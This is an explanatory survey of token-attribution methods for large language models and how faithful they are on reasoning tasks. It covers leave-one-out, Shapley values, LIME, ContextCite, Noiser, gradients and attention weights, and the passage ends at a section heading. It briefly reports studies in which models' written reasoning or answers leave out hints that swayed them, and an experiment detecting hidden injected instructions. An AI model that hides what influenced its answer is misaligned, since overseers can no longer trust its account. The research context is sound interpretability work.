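# How faithful token-attribution explanations of large language models are on reasoning benchmarks

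## What a token attribution is and what makes it faithful

Token attribution explains a piece of a large language model's output by scoring each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the preceding text for how much it contributed to that output. Software usually shows the scores as a heat map over the prompt. Developers use these maps to debug wrong answers, and people who have to act on a model's verdict, such as fact-checkers, can use them to see which part of the evidence the verdict is based on. Both uses require the map to be faithful, meaning that its high scores fall on text the model actually used. Faithfulness cannot be taken for granted on reasoning tasks, where an answer may depend on several scattered facts and on pages of intermediate working.

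### Tokens, logits and targets

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token; a rare word splits into several. Most current large language models have the decoder-only design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, in which the computation at each position draws only on the tokens up to that position. The model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$ and multiplies it with a stored vector $W_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The result, $\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$, is the token's logit, a raw score with no fixed range. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

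$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The system uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 steps, and from the second step on, the model's input includes the tokens it has already generated. Reasoning models write intermediate text, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the whole context into input, reasoning tokens and final output.

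Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so a gap of 1 means that the model favours one token over the other by about 2.7 to 1. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of models' mistakes, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated a gap of 1 as the smallest preference worth explaining.

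A token attribution is a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, one for each of the $n$ tokens of the context, for a stated target. The most direct way to obtain a score is to take token $i$ away and see how much the target loses:

$$s_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x \text{ without token } i)$$

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines input attribution this way. Other methods estimate the scores from the network's gradients or internal signals, without removing anything. Some methods give negative scores to tokens that count against an output. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes signed scores for a fixed response, with the log-probability of the response as the target. Other possible targets are the logit of a single token, a chosen span of the output, or the model's preference for one token over another.

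The choice of target can change the map completely. A small puzzle from Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, shows how. The prompt contains three worked examples and a question:

aa → aaaa
hh → hhhh
vvv → vvvvv
i → ?

The first two lines fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only the third line rules out doubling, so the answer is iii, not ii. Suppose that each letter is one token and that a model has solved the puzzle as intended. One can ask why its answer began with i rather than, say, v, and why it added a third i after ii instead of stopping. The scores below are invented, and each is the drop in the relevant logit difference when one line of the prompt is removed.

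| Line removed | Target: first letter is i, not v | Target: a third i, not a stop |
|---|---|---|
| aa → aaaa | 0 | 0 |
| hh → hhhh | 0 | 0 |
| vvv → vvvvv | −1 | 2 |
| i → | 4 | 1 |

For the first target, nearly all the support for the answer comes from the question line, while the third example counts against the answer because it makes the letter v more likely. For the second target, the third example matters most. The question "why did the model say iii?" covers both targets, so a map for the whole answer blends the two columns.

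### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, two properties that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, so an attribution map can have either property without the other.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense string with the same sequence of parts of speech. The grammatical pattern is enough to trigger the geographical answer. A faithful attribution map for the nonsense question would therefore have to give some weight to the words that carry the pattern, including "quickly" and "clouded". Most people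 would explain the answer to the original question by marking "Paris", and perhaps "where" and "located", so they would probably think a method that highlighted "quickly" and "clouded" was broken.

The nonsense question is an extreme case, and a controlled experiment by Shaib and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo-2 family on data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model then completed 92% of the facts correctly in the familiar wording, and 90% when antonyms destroyed the meaning but kept the pattern. Accuracy fell to 51% when the pattern came from another subject area, and to 22% when random words filled the right grammatical slots, so the model used more than the pattern. The training data made this reliance likely, but the team also found signs of it in off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4o.

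*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a sentiment model that classifies "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. A map based on attention weights highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", while a gradient-based map highlights "a" and "movie". The attention map looks more plausible, and in this case it is also more faithful. Across three models, however, the correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human highlights was close to zero.

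Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because they would trust the sensible-looking maps, even though every map would be false. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a milder version of this problem in practice. They gave a judge model another model's explanation of one answer and measured how much better the judge then predicted that model's answer to a second question. Step-by-step reasoning written by Llama-3-8B raised the judge's exact-match accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama's own answers, and by about 18 points on average when predicting those of two other models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question,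 which would help the judge predict any model's answers.

### Why there is no answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply a correct attribution map to compare others against, because if they understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Human highlights mark what a good answer should rest on, but the model may have reached the same answer another way, and when its answer is wrong, the highlights are even weaker evidence of how it got there. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) draws the usual conclusion that researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

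Statistics about the training data also do not show which words a model relies on. In MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for training models to recognise contradiction and entailment, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on MNLI need not use that association. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested such cues by having a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove a suspected cue while preserving the logical relation between the sentences, then measuring how far the probability of the associated label fell. Of ten suspected cues, the test confirmed nine for the classifier BERT but only six for its close relative RoBERTa, after training on the same data. RoBERTa was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT exploited. The same word in the same sentence can therefore deserve a high attribution score for one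 model and a score near zero for another. Determining which required changing the input, because no annotator could have told from the text alone.

Artificial tasks are a partial exception. In the letter puzzle, the decisive line is known by design, and a good attribution map should highlight it. But that line is the correct attribution only if the model used it to solve the puzzle, which is why Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the tasks and then discarded every wrong answer. They note that on real tasks it is generally unclear which example in a prompt mattered most, and a model may have ignored all of them and relied on what it already knew.

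### A definition in terms of interventions

People commonly call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. This definition captures what they want to know, but it is hard to use as a standard for experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two such processes.

Madsen and colleagues, a team at the interpretability developer Guide Labs, replace the phrase with two conditions that one can check. On their definition an attribution is faithful only relative to a particular model, a stated family of interventions (say, replacing any single token with a blank) and a tolerance $\xi$. Their first condition is agreement: the scores must predict what the interventions do. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the target's logit that one observes after an intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that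 the scores alone imply, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

has to hold across the family. The other condition, validity, concerns the interventions themselves. The model must have met inputs of the altered kind in training, or its developers must have explicitly prepared it for them.

A score defined as the effect of deleting one token predicts that effect perfectly by definition, but the sum of several such scores may not predict the effect of deleting those tokens together. Suppose that the film review stays clearly positive when any one of its three adjectives is deleted, because the other two still make it positive, and that each single deletion lowers the logit for "positive" by 0.2. The scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.6 for deleting all three, but the real drop might be 3. With a tolerance of 0.5, this map is faithful for single deletions and badly unfaithful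 for joint ones. Heat maps encourage readers to add scores this way. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of the tokens' contributions among the assumptions behind heat maps, but do not endorse it. Some scores, such as attention weights, are not measured in logits, so by themselves they predict no particular change, and an experiment can check only whether they rank the tokens correctly.

Validity is harder to secure. Deleting one of ten worked examples leaves an ordinary prompt, but deleting all but two words of a film review leaves an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to the usual replacements for a missing token, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks. Their definition suits their own model, Steerling-8B, which was trained on text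 with masked tokens, but the problem they describe is real for other models. When an attribution map does badly in a deletion test on an ordinary model, either the map or the test may be at fault.

The definition covers what the output depends on, but not how the model computes it. If two networks react identically to every intervention in the family, a given map is equally faithful to both, even if their inner workings differ. A map can also be faithful for one family of interventions and not for another, so we can't say whether a method is faithful without specifying the interventions. This limitation matters less given that Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness. They reasoned that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, and asked for degrees of faithfulness by model, task and type of input. A tolerance is one way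 to express a degree.

### Scores and written reasoning

Whether a token attribution is faithful is a separate question from whether a model's written reasoning is truthful. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. Final answers can acknowledge influences even less often. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found that when a user's suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of eleven frontier models credited it only 1–31% of the time. A token attribution does not rely on the model's own account, so it can give a high score to a hint that the written reasoning omits, or miss one that the reasoning acknowledges.

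### The tasks

Researchers have tested token attributions on tasks that range from one-line reviews to the logs of software agents:

- In classification the model labels a text, for example as a positive or negative film review (SST-2, IMDB), by news topic (AG News), or by whether one sentence contradicts another (e-SNLI).
- Multi-hop questions, as in MoreHopQA, require the model to chain several facts together.
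- Mathematics mostly means MATH, a collection of problems that take several steps to solve.
- Rule induction asks for a rule that fits a handful of examples, as in the letter puzzle.
- Logic puzzles include Knights and Knaves, whose characters either always tell the truth or always lie. In an example from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave; only Zoey can be the liar.
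- Code benchmarks such as EvalPlus ask for a short program.
- Agent tasks, as in GAIA2, involve long sequences of actions. The inputs that Tan and colleagues analysed there averaged 12,374 tokens, against 169 for EvalPlus and 116 for MATH.

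## Methods that alter the input or use gradients

Many attribution methods treat the language model as a function that turns an input into a number, such as the log-probability of its answer, and measure how that number changes when the input does. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, LIME, ReAGent and Noiser change the input and run the model again. Gradient methods differentiate the network to calculate the effect of very small changes to the input. Most of these ideas are older than large language models, but researchers still use them as components of newer methods and as baselines for comparison.

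### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores each unit of the prompt, which can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, by how much the target loses without it. With the log-probability of the model's response as the target, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of unit $u_i$ as

$$s_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{u_i\})$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the context that contains the units. A context of $n$ units takes $n+1$ model calls, one with the full context and one for each deletion. For an average GAIA2 input, token-level scores would take more than 12,000 calls, each on a very long text.

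AttriBoT reduces this computation with three shortcuts. Deleting text doesn't change a decoder-only model's computations for the text before it, so reusing them saves about half the work. A hierarchical search scores whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. A smaller model from the same family can also replace the large one to score the large model's response. Some combinations of these shortcuts ran at least 300 times faster on models with about 70 billion parameters.

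The coarse-to-fine search works only if the scores of a paragraph's sentences roughly add up to the paragraph's own score. They did on HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, where the correlation between the sum and the paragraph's score was 0.97. Liu and colleagues judged their shortcuts by how well these recovered the units with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores, so any mistake in leave-one-out itself carries over to the shortcuts.

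### Redundant evidence and Shapley values

Leave-one-out fails when a context contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the target is 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 otherwise, and either of two tokens, A and B, is enough to produce that answer. Deleting one leaves the other, so both score 0 even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. If the model instead needs both tokens, deleting either one changes the answer, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the value to be explained.

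The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, avoids both results. It considers every set $S$ of other tokens that might already be present, measures what token $i$ adds to each, and averages. In the notation of Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, slightly adapted,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\sum_{\substack{S \not\ni i\\ |S|=k-1}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

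where $v(S)$ is the value of the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present. With two tokens, A can join an empty prompt or join B. If either token suffices, A adds 1 to the empty prompt and 0 to B, and the average is 1/2. If the model needs both, A adds 0 to the empty prompt and 1 to B, and the average is again 1/2. B scores the same as A in each case.

The Shapley scores therefore add up to 1, as they should, but they are identical in two situations that a user may want to tell apart. Leave-one-out is the better method for finding out whether deleting A would change the answer, while Shapley values are better for finding out whether A contributed at all.

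Exact calculation is infeasible for ordinary prompts because an input of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets, or about $8 \times 10^{34}$ for the average MATH input of 116 tokens. Practical versions restrict the subsets or merge tokens. PartitionSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP library, divides a long input into spans and gives every token in a span the same score.

The formula also doesn't define what it means for a token to be absent. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common rules. One averages the model's output over the values that the missing features tend to take, given the features that are present. The other fills in the missing features without regard to the present ones. For text, the first is roughly like filling a gap with words that suit the sentence, and the second is like filling it with arbitrary words. Language-model versions often use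 a third rule, which is to delete the token. The choice of rule changes $v(S)$ and can change the scores.

TokenShapley keeps the calculation exact by replacing the function $v$. It stores each context token with a vector that represents the text before it. To explain an output token, it retrieves the stored entries whose vectors are closest to the current one and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The time needed to compute exact Shapley values for such a vote grows only with the square of the number of tokens. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% in token-level attribution on the Verifiability-Granular and QuoteSum benchmarks.

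But the scores explain the vote, and the language model may have reached its output in another way. The formula also gives a context token a positive score only if it is identical to the output token. This suits names and numbers copied from the context, but in the letter puzzle, the decisive line vvv → vvvvv could never receive a positive score for the output i because it contains no i.

### Fitting a linear model to many altered prompts

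LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, deletes random sets of units, records the model's output each time and fits a linear function to the results. A mask $z$ has a 1 for every unit that stays and a 0 for every unit that goes. With $m$ masks, the scores are the weights

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi(z^{(j)})\left(w \cdot z^{(j)} - f(z^{(j)})\right)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

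where $f(z)$ is the value of the target under mask $z$, $\pi$ gives more weight to prompts that resemble the original, and $R$ is a penalty that can push most weights to zero. The fitted function is called a surrogate because it stands in for the model. As Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) explain in *ContextCite*, one particular choice of $\pi$ makes the weights estimate Shapley values. This version, Kernel SHAP, relies most on prompts that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With ten units, a mask that keeps one unit or nine counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five.

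ContextCite instead keeps or drops each unit, usually a sentence, with equal probability and weights all masks equally. It fits a linear model to the log-odds of the response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model's output can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of probabilities. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This is possible because most responses depend on only a handful of sentences, and the number of calls needed grows linearly with the number of sentences that matter but only logarithmically with the total.

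To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random sets of sentences, predicted each result by adding the scores of the remaining sentences, and compared how the predictions and the actual probabilities ranked. This is a weaker form of Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition for faithfulness. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and gradient baselines on HotpotQA, questions about Wikipedia articles, and news summaries. In a separate experiment, attackers had hidden instructions in the context, so the experimenters knew which text had caused the response. For Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type.

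Redundancy remains a problem for the linear surrogate. Fitted without a penalty, it gives two tokens weights of 1/2 each whether either one suffices or the model needs both, and in both cases its predictions are off by 1/4 for all four combinations of present and absent tokens. More copies make the problem worse. When any one of five sentences suffices, each gets a Shapley value of 1/5 but a surrogate weight of only 1/16, the chance that the other four are all absent. A penalty that favours zeros may then set all five weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest holding out a few altered prompts to check the surrogate's predictions on the case at hand.

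Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. One paper gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes the referent of "He" from Charlie to John. Words depend on each other even more than sentences do. On DROP, a benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, word-level scores predicted the effects of deletion less well than sentence-level scores did on the other tasks.

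ContextCite can also miss a statement's dependence on the context when the statement follows from text the model has already written. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method alters the context but leaves the first sentence in place. Because the age follows from that sentence, it may appear not to depend on the context at all. Written reasoning contains many such steps, and other methods fail on them too.

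Many commercial models return text without probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which can handle these models by measuring how similar the answer to the altered input is to the original answer. MExGen scores sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. It can use leave-one-out, a local approximation of Shapley values called L-SHAP, or C-LIME, a form of LIME that deletes only a few units at a time. C-LIME makes 5 or 10 model calls per unit, whereas LIME by default makes thousands regardless of input length.

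The MExGen team deleted the highest-scored text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. With Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about single paragraphs, the areas for the three MExGen methods were 57.0 for L-SHAP, 56.4 for C-LIME and 54.9 for leave-one-out, compared with 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. Leave-one-out scored close to the more elaborate L-SHAP and C-LIME, so redundant evidence probably plays a small part in such paragraphs. The language models' own rankings of their input did worse than all three MExGen methods on most comparisons, although DeepSeek-V3 tied with leave-one-out on one set of news articles.

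The same team showed maps to 88 machine-learning practitioners. Participants found maps that used text similarity more faithful than maps that used the model's log-probabilities, by 57% to 35%, but log-probabilities had been the better all-round choice in the automated tests. People can judge only how plausible a map looks, so the automated result deserves more weight here.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that does most of its computation in a single training stage. The method learns from many examples how a model's attention weights relate to the effects of deleting parts of the input, and can then score a new prompt with little further computation.

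### Replacing tokens and adding noise

A prompt with holes in it may be an out-of-distribution input, so some methods disturb tokens without deleting them. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, fill the holes with another model's suggestions. ReAGent starts from random scores and repeats the following steps for one output token:

1. Pick 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa, a small model trained to fill gaps in text, considers likely.
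2. Measure the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the original output token.
3. Add $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the score of every replaced token and subtract the same amount from all the others.
4. Stop if the output token remains among the model's top three predictions after replacement of the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

A softmax then turns the totals into a distribution. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, each replaced token gains $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, whether or not it contributed to the fall. Separating the important tokens from those that happened to be replaced alongside them therefore requires many rounds with different selections.

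ReAGent took 108 to 364 rounds on average, depending on the model, and thousands when random tokens replaced RoBERTa's suggestions. Each round requires two model calls, one for the measurement and one for the stopping check, and Zhao and Shan average the results of three runs. Explaining a single output token with RoBERTa's suggestions therefore takes roughly 650 to 2,200 calls. Leave-one-out would need 37 calls for a 36-token prompt.

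When RoBERTa generates fluent replacements, it may restore the original word if the surrounding text makes it predictable, so the word will seem unimportant. In a mathematics problem, a likely substitute for a number is another number, which produces a different but valid problem. The score then reflects how much the answer depends on that particular value, which may be what a user wants to know, but not the effect of removing the information.

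Noiser leaves all the words in place. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, add random noise to a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. For each token $i$, a binary search finds the largest factor $k_i$ by which the method can scale a noise vector $\mathbf{n}$ without changing the model's top prediction. Noiser then takes the smallest of these factors, $k_{\min}$, applies it to every token in turn and records the loss of probability:

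$$s_i = p(y \mid X) - p(y \mid X \text{ with } \mathbf{e}_i + k_{\min}\mathbf{n})$$

Here $y$ is the predicted token and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Since $k_{\min}$ is the largest amount that the most fragile token can tolerate, none of these disturbances changes the prediction. This limit is meant to keep the inputs close to normal text. The method uses ten noise vectors and a ten-step search. If each vector needs its own search, that makes about 110 calls per input token.

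Noiser adds noise to one token at a time, so redundancy affects it much as it affects leave-one-out. When a fact appears twice in the input, the model can still use one copy if the other is noisy. The noisy vector usually corresponds to no word, so it may be unlike any input the model was trained on, even if it is close to the original embedding.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods need the network's weights, which rules out models that are available only through an interface, but they are cheap. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f$ for every token, that is, how fast the target $f$ changes as each number in the token's embedding changes. A plain gradient score is the size of this vector. Input times gradient multiplies it with the embedding itself:

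$$s_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f$$

This estimates how much the target would decrease if a vector of zeros replaced the token's embedding, assuming $f$ is linear between the two.

That assumption fails when the model already has more evidence than it needs. Let $x$ be the amount of evidence for an answer and let the target be

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$$

The target equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and stays at 1 for all larger values. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient and input times gradient are both 0, even though removing all the evidence by setting $x$ to 0 would lower the target from 1 to 0.

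Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up the gradients along the way from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the evidence's full contribution. In practice, software averages the gradients at a number of points along the path, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

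The same function describes the two redundant tokens if $x = a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). When the model needs both tokens, the product $ab$ describes them instead. The methods then fall into two groups.

| Method | Either token suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient; input times gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
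| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights, no penalty | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Integrated gradients satisfies an axiom called completeness, which means the scores add up to the difference in the target between the input and the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives this from the fundamental theorem of line integrals, which states that the integral of the gradient along any path equals the total change between its ends. Completeness rules out the all-zero scores that plain gradients give for redundant evidence.

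Every score also depends on the baseline. For the function above at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 1 gives 0 and a baseline of −1 gives 2. All three scores satisfy completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as the baseline. Language models don't normally receive zero vectors or the scaled-down word embeddings along the path, so the gradients there may reveal little about how the model processes real text.

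### What the axioms leave open

Integrated gradients also satisfies other axioms. For example, a feature that the function ignores gets a score of 0, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Proofs use these axioms, along with completeness and a few more, to single out integrated gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), however, every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore give no reason to prefer a straight line from the zero vector when the input is text.

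More seriously, completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Consider three functions that all equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. The function $f$ from above is flat at $x = 2$, $x/2$ is rising there, and a third function rises to 1.5 and then falls back to 1. With baseline 0, a complete method has to give the single feature $x$ a score of 1 in all three cases, so a user cannot tell from the score whether increasing $x$ slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradients at $x = 2$, which are 0, 1/2 and −1, show this correctly.

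Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Shapley-based SHAP values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Someone who uses only the scores from such a method to infer how the model responds to changes in a feature near the current input cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

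The proof requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood of its current value, and the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same argument works for discrete features with enough possible values. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with suitable behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but purely linear models do not.

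The theorem concerns the worst case because it requires an inference rule that works for every model in the class. A particular trained language model may be far from that case. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, on eight datasets of tables and images, but not on text. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether an answer depends on a sentence, one would delete or rewrite the sentence and see whether the answer changes.

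*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that gradients, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give credit to features that have no statistical association with the correct answer. This is another common criticism, but it is less damaging for faithfulness because a model can use such a feature to cancel noise in another one. The model then depends on the feature, so a faithful map should show it.

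### How the methods compare on short prompts

Researchers working with text classifiers still use the older methods directly. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, for instance, found SHAP and integrated gradients about equally good overall, though SHAP was better at finding words that count against a label and integrated gradients was better at finding words that support it. For text generation, Noiser's developers ran one of the broader comparisons, testing it against nine other methods on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

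None of the three tasks, Known, LongRA and WikiBio, requires extended reasoning. In Known, the model completes a factual statement such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". In LongRA, it has to produce a word such as "Tokyo" after a passage that mentions Japan, then an irrelevant sentence, then the word "capital". In WikiBio, it continues a short encyclopaedia text.

The faithfulness score combines comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes when high-scored tokens are removed, with sufficiency, which is how well the output is preserved when only those tokens remain. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between a method's result and the result from random scores, so 0 means no better than chance. Occlusion in the table is a form of leave-one-out. The figures are averages over the six models.

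| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio | Answerability rate on Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 | 45% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 | 39% |

Noiser had the highest faithfulness score for every model on every task, but the test removes or keeps each token with a probability that depends on its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a method with higher attribution scores on average can therefore keep more text in the sufficiency test and look better for that reason alone. The same objection applies to ReAGent, which came first in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons when Zhao and Shan tested it on six older GPT and OPT models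 with nearly the same faithfulness metrics.

In the LongRA column, eight of the nine baselines have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the averages for that task are unreliable.

Noiser's compute-intensive search may also be unnecessary. When Ghasemi Madani and colleagues scaled the noise by its expected length instead, the average score on Known fell only from 1.81 to 1.72, and both Gemma models scored higher than with the search.

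The answerability test gives a different ranking. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues took the half of the words that a method had scored highest, showed them to a judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and counted how often it could name the original output. The judge succeeded in 51% of cases with Occlusion and 45% with Noiser. Noiser led by 0.44 to 0.36 on a second measure, the total attribution that the selected words received in the successful cases, but that measure favors methods that concentrate their scores. The researchers present answerability as a measure of plausibility, and it should not count as evidence of faithfulness, because a judge with knowledge of LeBron James can answer "basketball" from his name alone, whichever words the explained model relied on.

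## Methods that trace information through the model's layers

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and gradients measure how a model's output responds to changes in its input. Attention rollout, value zeroing, information flow routes (IFR) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead use the intermediate results of the model's computation to divide up the credit within each layer and trace it back to the input tokens. A normal run of the network produces most of the values they need, so all of them except value zeroing take little more compute than that run, even for long contexts.

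### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and updates it in every layer. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. An attention head computes a query from $x_i$, and a key and a value from the vector $x_j$ at every position $j$ that $i$ can attend to. It scores how well the query matches each key, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then sums the values, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Next, the feed-forward block processes each position separately. The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

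In the notation of Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, slightly adapted, the layer's output is

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j) + m_i$$

where $f^h(x_j)$ is the value vector from position $j$ after multiplication with the output matrix of head $h$, and $m_i$ is the output of the feed-forward block. The equation omits bias terms and treats normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each block, as a fixed linear step.

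This decomposition is exact for a single layer once the attention weights are known, but it doesn't give scores for the input tokens. After the first layer, $x_j$ is a mixture of token $j$ and earlier tokens, so a method has to trace its share back through the earlier layers. Also, $m_i$ is a non-linear function of everything the attention heads have collected at position $i$, so the equation doesn't divide it among the tokens.

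### Why attention weights mislead

It is tempting to use $\alpha_{ij}$ itself as the score. Suppose that one head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, and that their transformed value vectors are (0, 0.5) and (10, 5). The head then adds

$$0.8 \cdot (0,\ 0.5) = (0,\ 0.4) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \cdot (10,\ 5) = (2,\ 1)$$

Token A has four times the weight of token B, but A's contribution is only 0.4 and B's is 3, measured by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries).

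Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, observed this in BERT, which they ran on 992 Wikipedia passages. Full stops, commas and the special tokens that mark the start of the text and the breaks between its parts received very large attention weights but contributed little. For the separator token, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. Common words generally had short vectors, but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency. A heat map of raw attention can therefore highlight a comma that contributed almost nothing.

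### Attention rollout

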